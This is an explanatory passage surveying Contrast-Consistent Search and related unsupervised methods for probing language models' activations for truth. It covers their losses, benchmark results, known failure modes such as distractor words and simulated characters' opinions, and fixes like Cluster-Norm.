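*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested the effect of imbalance on two of the original datasets. CCS became considerably worse on film reviews once the split between answers reached 20 to 80, and on RTE, a set of questions about whether one text implies another, once it reached 10 to 90. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets. The post points out that nobody can guarantee this balance without labels, so the original tests weren't completely unsupervised.

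Subtracting the means also doesn't completely remove the last word's effect if that effect varies between texts. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how a word that appears in both members of a pair can still mislead the probe. Suppose half the pairs contain the word "banana" and the other half "shed". Along some coordinate, changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" might add 10 in the "banana" pairs and 6 in the "shed" pairs. The average is 8, so subtracting the means leaves a difference of +2 in the "banana" pairs and −2 in the "shed" pairs, and the probe can meet the method's criteria by detecting "banana".

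Laurito and colleagues tested this with film reviews on Mistral-7B, repeating an experiment by Farquhar and others. CCS was about 53 per cent accurate when each text contained a distracting word. Laurito's team then grouped similar pairs and subtracted the means within each group. To avoid grouping the texts by truth, they grouped the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations, where the effect of truth should cancel. This method raised accuracy to about 77 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for supervised logistic regression.

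### The two terms of the loss

After subtraction, CCS fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights w and the constant b are the same for every text. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two members of a pair, the loss for that pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

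The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

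Each term alone has a degenerate solution, in which the probe reaches zero loss without telling the two texts apart. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that gives every text a probability of 0 has zero confidence loss. With both terms, a probe that always gives the two texts the same probability p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p². The minimum of this loss is 0.2, at p = 0.4, so a probe can only do better by giving the two texts different probabilities.

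Farquhar and others later proved that arbitrary features, not just truth, can give a low loss. The loss also doesn't determine which group is the true one, because reversing the signs of w and b changes every p to 1 − p, and the loss stays the same if the two probabilities add up to one.

This symmetry makes the loss non-convex, as swapping hidden units did in the second section. Halfway between a good probe and its reversed copy, every probability is 0.5, so the loss rises to 0.25. Burns and colleagues fitted the probe from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss, a choice that doesn't require labels.

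### How the probe answers a question

Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS averages them:

p(Yes) = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is ½ (0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. The probe answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5, assuming someone has decided which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

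Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since σ always increases and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when

w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > 0

Only the difference between the two activations matters, so the probe doesn't need to separate all true texts from all false ones. Suppose the probe scores the true text 0.4 and the false text 0.1 in one pair, and 0.9 and 0.6 in another. A threshold of 0.5 would misclassify two of the four texts, but comparing the scores within each pair identifies the true text both times.

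For the same reason, the probe's outputs aren't reliable as probabilities. Fry and colleagues applied CCS to the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ using UnifiedQA, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The probe on the encoder gave much more confident answers than the probe on the decoder, whose outputs clustered around 0.5, but the encoder's probe was only 52.3 per cent accurate, compared with 97.8 per cent for the decoder's. UnifiedQA's training had included BoolQ, which may have helped the decoder's probe but doesn't explain why the less accurate probe was more confident. Fry and colleagues recommend against treating the outputs as probabilities. In their 2026 tests, Canavan and colleagues score each pair by the difference between its activations along the probe's direction.

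### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and other subjects. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, fitted the probes on 60 per cent of them and tested on the rest. They phrased each question in about nine ways and averaged the results.

They compared CCS with the models' own answers, which they obtained by checking which answer a model considered more probable. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers moved the threshold until each answer came out half the time. This calibration helped because the datasets were balanced. For the supervised ceiling, they trained logistic regression on the correct labels for the same activations. These are the percentages of correct answers:

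| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were 90.5 per cent accurate, compared with 77.6 per cent for CCS.

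CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, without using labels. Excluding T5, the lead falls to about two points. CCS also fell 12.5 points short of the supervised ceiling, so the activations contained a good deal of readable information that it didn't find. Its accuracy varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

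These were 2022 models, and CCS has done less well in some later comparisons. The first section reported CCS scores from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. That paper also tested a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This method beat CCS by 10 points on GSM8K, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca.

### Does CCS only recover the model's own answers?

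A probe for truth would be most useful when a model's output is false. Burns and colleagues tried to create this situation by starting each prompt with a series of wrong or absurd answers, such as "Where were the 1992 Olympics held? The 1992 Olympics were held on the moon." They expected models to imitate these and answer incorrectly, even if the models' activations still contained the right answer.

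Only UnifiedQA's answers became much worse. Their accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. GPT-J's and RoBERTa's own answers improved.

When Burns and colleagues put correct answers before the question instead of false ones, the models behaved in much the same way. The false answers may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because the prefix was unlike the model's training text, rather than because the model imitated them. The prefix did make numbers more probable as answers, even to questions about sentiment, which is some evidence of imitation. But Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was trying to deceive.

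The result also depended on which activations CCS used. CCS remained accurate with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, but with those from its decoder, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers fell. The encoder is further from the output, so the prefix may have affected only later stages of the computation.

Another experiment gives better evidence that CCS can find information that the model's output doesn't contain. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and put the proposed answer in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last token had no obvious connection to the question. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate using that token's activation, while the best accuracy they could get from the output was 71.6 per cent. But they tested only one model and one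 dataset this way, and sentiment is easy to detect.

### Transfer between datasets

CCS could do well on one dataset by finding something specific to it. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and used it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 71.2 per cent without transfer. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

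This transfer rules out a probe that has learned only which answer word is more common in one dataset. But the test data weren't completely unseen, because the researchers computed new means for each dataset before applying the probe. They also generally chose the better of the two signs for each test set. If they did so here, the probe could have ranked true answers higher in one dataset and false ones higher in another without losing any accuracy. In all ten datasets, people had already decided which of two answers was right, so a direction that tracks what people would say is correct could transfer just as well.

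### Finding the direction with PCA

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without the CCS loss. For each pair, they took the difference between the two activations after subtracting the means:

d = (h⁺ − μ⁺) − (h⁻ − μ⁻)

They then used principal component analysis (PCA), as Vicidomini later did, to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·d)² over all pairs. The probe assigns a pair to one group if v·d is positive and to the other if it is negative. In the example with cats and snakes, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so PCA finds the truth coordinate.

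Bolukbasi and others used a similar method in 2016 to find a direction for gender from pairs such as "she" and "he". They knew which word in each pair was female, whereas Burns and colleagues didn't need to know which text was true.

PCA averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, averaged 70.2 per cent. Since all three ways of choosing a direction performed almost equally well, most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, and the CCS loss adds little.

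There is also a mathematical reason why PCA and CCS are similar. Let a and c be the values of the two centred activations along a direction. Laurito and colleagues write the variance of their difference as

Var(a − c) = E(a²) + E(c²) − 2E(ac)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which also makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when a and c have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. PCA therefore rewards both of the things that the CCS loss rewards.

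The experiments by Fry and colleagues support the argument. They averaged over five datasets and activations from three models:

| Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| PCA | 73.1% |
| Supervised | 86.7% |

Even random directions did much better than chance, because most other differences between the two texts had been removed before anyone fitted a probe. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of its unusual training data and not because of the exact form of its loss.

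CCS and PCA found different directions despite their similar accuracy, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.17. Even CCS directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.78. Many directions can be used to answer most of the questions in a dataset correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't show that any one of them is the model's representation of truth.

### What each term of the loss contributes

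Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the CCS loss by removing one term at a time. They used the activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and fitted each probe from 30 random starting points. They also made the confidence term symmetric, so that a probability near 1 counts as confident just as one near 0 does. These are the average accuracies on five datasets where CCS had worked well:

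| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Surprisingly, the confidence term alone kept most of the accuracy, although Burns and colleagues had added it only to prevent a degenerate solution. It didn't create another degenerate solution, partly because Schouten and Bloem left out the constant b. Without b, the probe's weighted sums average zero over each group of centred activations, so the probe can't give every text a probability near 0.

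They also checked whether the consistency term would work alone if they prevented its degenerate solution in another way. They fixed the length of w at 1, so that the weights couldn't all be zero, and removed any directions along which the training activations didn't vary. With both changes, the consistency term alone reached only 58 to 74 per cent accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than prevent the degenerate solution.

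Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. If w has a fixed length, the probabilities can be near 0 or 1 only if the activations are far from zero along w. On the film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. Probes trained with only the consistency term had almost no overlap with the highest-variance directions.

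To see why this helps, compare two directions. Along one, a pair's activations have the values 1 and −0.8, which are nearly opposite. Along the other, both have the value 0.05, so the pair doesn't differ at all:

| Values | Probabilities | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.73 and 0.31 | 0.0017 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.0006 | 0.26 |

The consistency loss is lower for the direction that can't distinguish the texts, because both of its values are close to zero. Both probabilities are therefore close to 0.5 and add up to about one. The confidence loss corrects this by penalising values close to zero.

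But because the confidence term penalises small values, it will steer the probe away from truth if the model represents truth along a direction with little variance. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative contrast consistency, meaning that the sum of the two values is small compared with the values themselves. In the table, 1 and −0.8 meet this condition because they add up to only 0.2. The values 0.05 and 0.05 don't, because their sum is 0.1, twice as large as either of them.

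### Replacing the search with an eigenproblem

Relative contrast consistency has an exact solution, so there is no need to search from random starting points. For a direction v of length 1, let a = v·h⁺ and c = v·h⁻ be the values of a pair's centred activations. Schouten and Bloem subtract the variation of the activations themselves from the variation of the differences:

Σ (a − c)² − Σ (a² + c²) = −2 Σ ac

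The result is large when a and c are far from zero and have opposite signs. PCA maximises only the first sum, so it can choose a direction along which the two texts are nearly the same, as long as both vary enough.

Suppose that along one direction, half the pairs have the values 10 and 7, and the other half −10 and −7. Along a second direction, the values are 1 and −1, or −1 and 1. The squared difference is 9 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so PCA chooses the first. But −2ac is −140 along the first and 2 along the second, so Schouten and Bloem's method chooses the second, where the two texts in each pair have opposite values.

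To find the best direction, they build a matrix from the activations:

K = −Σ (h⁺h⁻ᵀ + h⁻h⁺ᵀ)

Here h⁺h⁻ᵀ is the table of products between every coordinate of h⁺ and every coordinate of h⁻. The quantity to maximise equals vᵀKv, and it is greatest when v is the eigenvector of K with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount:

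Kv = λv

Standard software solves this directly and always returns the same direction, apart from its sign. Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that divides by the variation of the activations instead of subtracting it. Neither version distinguishes between the direction that best separates true texts from false ones and the direction along which a text's activation moves when its truth changes.

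They compared these methods with 30 runs of CCS, using the activation either at the answer or at the full stop after it. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | PCA | Eigenproblem, subtracting | Eigenproblem, dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
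| ent_bank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

In the first two rows, PCA was close to chance while CCS was almost perfect with the same contrast pairs, so the pairs don't always account for most of a probe's accuracy. The differences within the pairs did contain the information, because the second principal component was 97 per cent accurate for the cities and 92 per cent for the reviews. The first component captured another feature, probably because that feature varied more overall. How a method chooses its direction can therefore matter a great deal when truth isn't the most salient difference.

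The eigenproblem matched CCS closely where CCS gave the same result on every run. Elsewhere, its accuracy fell between the lowest and highest CCS runs, and was sometimes below the median. Using the eigenproblem removes the variation between runs but doesn't guarantee a good result.

The variation between runs is still a problem in recent work with CCS. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) fitted CCS 100 times to the middle layer of Gemma 3, and only 70 of the probes reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out factual questions. The paper analysed only those 70, so it used known answers to choose among the probes.

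### Reading the eigenvalues

The eigenproblem also gives a full list of directions, ranked by how strongly the two texts contrast along each one. If the pairs differ in a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues were more evenly spread for SNLI, where the CCS runs varied widely.

COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, had two eigenvalues that stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the strongest contrast along the first direction and found that unpleasant answers had higher values than pleasant ones. In one question, a host served dinner to his guests, and the choice is between two possible effects: the guests were gracious, or they went hungry. The answer that they went hungry scored 3.2, and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. The two answers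 to a question differed in sentiment as well as plausibility, and sentiment had the stronger effect on the activations.

The second direction predicted the plausible answer with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run, so the model's activations did contain information about the answer that the top direction missed. A researcher can use the eigenvalues to detect, without any labels, that the pairs differ in more than one way. But they still have to read the examples or check some answers to find out which direction tracks the answers.

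Researchers can also vary two features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements about each city, affirming or denying that it was in the correct country or an incorrect one. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether they would be true without any "not", and the third by whether they contained a "not". The second direction ranks affirmative statements correctly but negated ones in reverse. A probe that mostly followed such a direction would fail on negated statements in the same way as Vicidomini's probe in the first section.

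## How to check what an unsupervised truth probe has found

An unsupervised truth probe can answer most questions in a dataset correctly and still be detecting something other than truth. Burns and colleagues considered this unlikely for CCS, because they expected few other features in a model to give a statement and its negation opposite values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), with two proofs and with experiments in which the probes found a feature other than truth.

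### Any feature of the questions can satisfy the loss

CCS assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the "Yes" and "No" texts in each pair, and minimises the sum of a consistency term, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first theorem is that, for every rule r that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe that has zero loss and answers "Yes" exactly when r is 1. The proof is to set p⁺ = r and p⁻ = 1 − r.

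Suppose a researcher adds the word "shed" to both texts for half of the questions and "banana" to both texts for the other half, without looking at the answers. Let r be 1 for "shed" and 0 for "banana":

| Added word | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | p(Yes) = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shed | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | 1 |
| banana | 0 | 1 | (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | 0 |

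This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers depend only on the added word. The same substitution works for any other rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 questions into two groups, and each of them has a probe with zero loss. (A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as it likes.)

The second theorem shows that for any probe and any rule, whatever the probe's loss, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers follow the rule. The new probe keeps the first probe's probabilities for every pair on which the first probe already agrees with the rule, and replaces each p with 1 − p for the other pairs. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sums, 1.1 and 0.9, both differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term doesn't change, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The original confidence term would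 fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so the proof uses a symmetric version that also counts a probability near 1 as confident. Farquhar and colleagues also used that version in their experiments.

Neither theorem shows that CCS will find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues concede that training might not reach it and that a linear probe might not be able to express it. But the theorems do show that if CCS finds truth, its loss can't be the only reason. The activations, the prompts or the training procedure must also contribute, and only experiments can show whether these favour truth.

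Requiring the probe to be linear doesn't restrict it much on the training data, because activations usually have more coordinates than there are examples. On new pairs, the probe can follow a rule only if the activations encode something that corresponds to it.

### How a word in both texts can mislead a linear probe

It isn't obvious that a linear probe could follow the "banana" rule on new pairs. CCS answers a question by comparing the two texts in a pair, and both contain the same added word, so anything the word contributes equally to both should cancel.

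To follow the rule, the probe must give a high probability to texts with "Yes" and "shed" or with "No" and "banana", and a low probability to the other two pairs. This is an exclusive-or, a feature that depends on whether two other features match. As the first section showed, a linear probe can't compute a match from two separate features, but it can read one that the model has already computed.

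Let a be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and let b be +1 for "shed" and −1 for "banana". Suppose the model has a direction A for the answer, a direction B for the added word, and a direction C for their combination:

activation = aA + bB + abC

The "Yes" texts have the activation A + bB + bC. Since b is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, their average is A, and subtracting it leaves bB + bC. The "No" texts have an average of −A, and subtracting that leaves bB − bC. The difference within a pair is then

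(bB + bC) − (bB − bC) = 2bC

The added word's own direction, B, has cancelled, but C remains and perfectly separates the "shed" pairs from the "banana" pairs. If the model had no direction C, the difference would be zero and the probe couldn't find the added word.

Truth has the same form. Let t be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". A text is true when its answer matches the correct one, so truth adds a term atT to the activation, for some direction T. If the dataset is balanced, this adds 2tT to the difference. A probe could therefore find either C or T, and both PCA and CCS tend to find the one along which the differences vary more. Removing every combination that involves the answer word wouldn't help, because it would also remove truth.

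Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models encode combinations of separate features. The experiments used statements about cities, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of the statements contained the word "not". A linear probe on Llama-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although the model has no obvious use for this information. A probe that could read only the two separate features would get at most 75 per cent right. A probe on a copy of the model with shuffled weights did no better than that, so the model seems to learn the combination during training.

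The activations varied much less along the combined direction than along the directions for the separate words. This may explain why such combinations rarely cause problems for supervised probes, which can use the stronger directions. CCS is more vulnerable to them because subtracting the means removes the direction for the answer word, which would otherwise be the strongest.

It isn't clear why models encode these combinations. They may help with later computations, or they may be a side effect of one word slightly changing how the model processes another. A side effect would be enough to mislead CCS. In the last section's example, changing the answer had a larger effect in the "banana" pairs than in the "shed" pairs, and that difference is an exclusive-or feature even if the model never uses it.

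### Adding distractions on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by adding distracting features to the prompts. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means (which sorts the differences into two clusters) with 50 random seeds each. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss.

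The first experiment added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, all three methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) identified the reviews' sentiment well with the ordinary prompts. With the added words, their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in their starting points, so which feature CCS finds can depend on chance.

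The effect varied by task and model. On a task about the topics of encyclopedia entries, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still found it, and CCS sometimes did. The added words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS probes still learned to detect the added word.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction than ending prompts with "banana". Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it several times to get a similarly clear result in T5-FLAN-XXL.

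This doesn't establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same score by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in a text, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. One could test this by having Alice express her opinion in other words, for example by saying she would happily watch the film again.

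The third experiment therefore only implied Alice's opinion. The prompts asked for the topic of a text, and half the texts were about companies. In the examples at the start of each prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She hadn't answered the final question, so the probe couldn't detect a stated opinion.

With Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did relatively well on the other topics. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other topics. If they had used companies, a probe that was wrong about every company would have appeared to be right about all of them. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, and so did CCS with T5-FLAN-XXL. With T5-11B, the probes seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company, with or without Alice's opinion.

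Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment with three smaller models and couldn't reproduce the result. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on the companies, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The model's own answers did follow Alice, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96 to 39 per cent. Burns and colleagues had hoped that CCS would find the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, as most of the probes did here. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral represents Alice's opinion less clearly than Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters.

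### Changing the instructions

A researcher can also check for problems without adding a distraction, by rewording the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect which answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA. One prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. Another began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A third gave the same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did better with either of the last two prompts than with the first. The other two models did not show this pattern consistently.

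Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they also ran this test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, in per cent:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Supervised logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, so the information was just as easy to read each time. If better instructions had improved how the model processed the question, any probe should have become more accurate. The instructions seem instead to have changed how prominent the information was.

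This makes it hard to choose a prompt. A researcher with labels could pick the prompt that gives the highest accuracy, but the method is supposed to work without labels. Without them, there is no principled way to decide which prompt brings out the knowledge stored in the model.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two independent methods that are each 80 per cent accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the questions. CCS and PCA always agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues took this as evidence that the consistency term contributes little, but the evidence is fairly weak, because any two methods will tend to be right about the same questions if some questions are easier than others.

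### Choosing the sign

Even when an unsupervised probe finds truth, it doesn't show which of its two groups is the true one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) call this sign ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to resolve it.

Choosing the better sign raises the score even if the probe knows nothing. Suppose a probe guesses independently on each of n questions. The number of correct answers has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Choosing the better sign turns every result below the mean into an equally large result above it, so the expected accuracy is

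½ + (√n/2) × √(2/π) / n ≈ ½ + 0.4/√n

Burns and colleagues tested on 400 examples from most datasets, for which this gives 52 per cent. With 40 examples, it would give about 56 per cent.

It is cleaner to choose the sign on a separate labelled set. Mallen and colleagues reverse a probe if its AUROC is below 0.5 on a validation set taken from the same kind of data as the training set. This takes few labels. CCS separated the two groups with 71 per cent accuracy on average in 2022. At that accuracy, if the probe's errors are independent, one labelled question gives the wrong sign 29 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 11 questions does so about 7 per cent of the time.

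In principle, you can tell which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements without using labels. Burns and colleagues suggest joining one statement from each group with "and". Because one of the two is false, the combined statement is also false, so whichever group the probe puts it in should be the false group. This works only if the probe has found truth and can also detect it in compound statements.

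### Comparing with random directions

The 52 per cent baseline assumes that a probe's guesses are independent, but a linear probe's guesses aren't, even if its weights are random. The same direction scores every pair, so a probe that happens to point slightly towards truth will tend to be right about all of them, and one that points slightly away will tend to be wrong about all of them until someone reverses its sign.

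In the last section's example with cats and snakes, the differences within the pairs were (0, 2) and (0, −2). A random direction (w₁, w₂) gives them scores of 2w₂ and −2w₂. Unless w₂ is exactly zero, the direction puts the two questions in different groups, and choosing the better sign makes it 100 per cent accurate without any training.

Real activations vary in many other ways, but choosing the better sign still raises the accuracy of random probes a lot. Mallen and colleagues cite Roger (2023), who found that some random probes score highly only because of this choice. On some easy datasets, random directions averaged about 75 per cent accuracy. Without the choice, the average would be 50 per cent, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely. The 63.9 per cent that Fry and colleagues reported for random directions must therefore also depend on choosing the sign.

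Since the contrast pairs account for so much of the accuracy, a trained probe should be judged by how much it improves on random directions. If CCS scores 80 per cent where random directions average 75, training has added only 5 percentage points.

Mallen and colleagues use a stricter version of this baseline. They draw ten million random directions, choose each one's sign on one kind of data and test it on another, so that no direction benefits from having its sign chosen on the test set. This shows how a trained probe ranks among random ones. They found that directions which separate the answers reasonably well are still fairly common.

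Roger also ran CCS 20 times in a row, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. A researcher who finds one direction that works well would therefore also have to consider many others.

### Grouping pairs before subtracting the means

Cluster-Norm, Laurito and colleagues' method from the last section, groups pairs by the average of their two activations and subtracts the means within each group. Its clustering algorithm sets the number of groups automatically.

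The algebra above shows why this should work. With truth included, the activation is aA + bB + abC + atT. Since a is +1 for one text in a pair and −1 for the other, averaging the two activations cancels every term containing a and leaves bB. The algorithm can therefore group the pairs by the added word but not by the correct answer. Within the "shed" group, b is always +1, so the "Yes" texts have the activation A + B + C + tT. If "Yes" is correct for half of the group, the mean is A + B + C, and subtracting it leaves the truth term, tT.

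The results for Mistral-7B on film reviews, in per cent, show a large improvement in three of four cases:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary subtraction | Cluster-Norm | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues used the grouping only for training. When they tested the probes, they subtracted the ordinary means, because new data might not belong to any of the training groups. The improvement therefore comes from finding a better direction, not from normalizing the test data by group. Cluster-Norm also usually helped on five other models, though not on Phi-2 in the experiment with Alice's opinion.

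Like ordinary subtraction, this method works poorly when the answers are unbalanced, but here they must be balanced within each group. Alice's opinions in these experiments were random, so "positive" was correct for about half of the reviews she liked. A real expert would usually be right. If Alice were right 90 per cent of the time, each group would have a 90 to 10 split between positive and negative reviews, and subtracting the group means would remove most of the difference between true and false.

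### Knowledge or a character's opinion

Cluster-Norm made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues changed the instructions. PCA still scored 66 per cent with the plain prompt and 79 with the other two, and the CCS scores changed by at most a point. They explain that these prompts contain no distracting feature to remove. The instructions change the kind of knowledge the model displays, and the method can't separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

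The algebra also explains this limit. Suppose a character's answer to a question is c, which is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". A text agrees with the character when a and c match, so agreement adds a term of the form ac to the activation, just as truth adds one of the form at. If the prompt states the character's opinion, that opinion also affects the average of the pair, and Cluster-Norm can use it to form groups. But if the opinion is only implied, the average may not reflect it. In that case, the character's opinion and the truth have the same structure, and the probe will detect whichever is more prominent.

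Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more consistency requirements to the loss may not exclude them.

Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably has only a few such features, so a researcher could list them and identify the right one. In a discussion post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disagree. They think there could be a great many, some of which appear only with particular prompts, and that even a short list might be hard to check, because a capable model could simulate another agent that differs from the model only on the question at hand.

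They have little direct evidence for this. They built a dataset of claims associated with particular political positions and mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that had found those beliefs. The probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy, perhaps because Chinchilla was too weak, because the code had a bug, or because the hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95 per cent, and one gave it 75. They say they would reconsider if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether a set of features includes the model's own knowledge.

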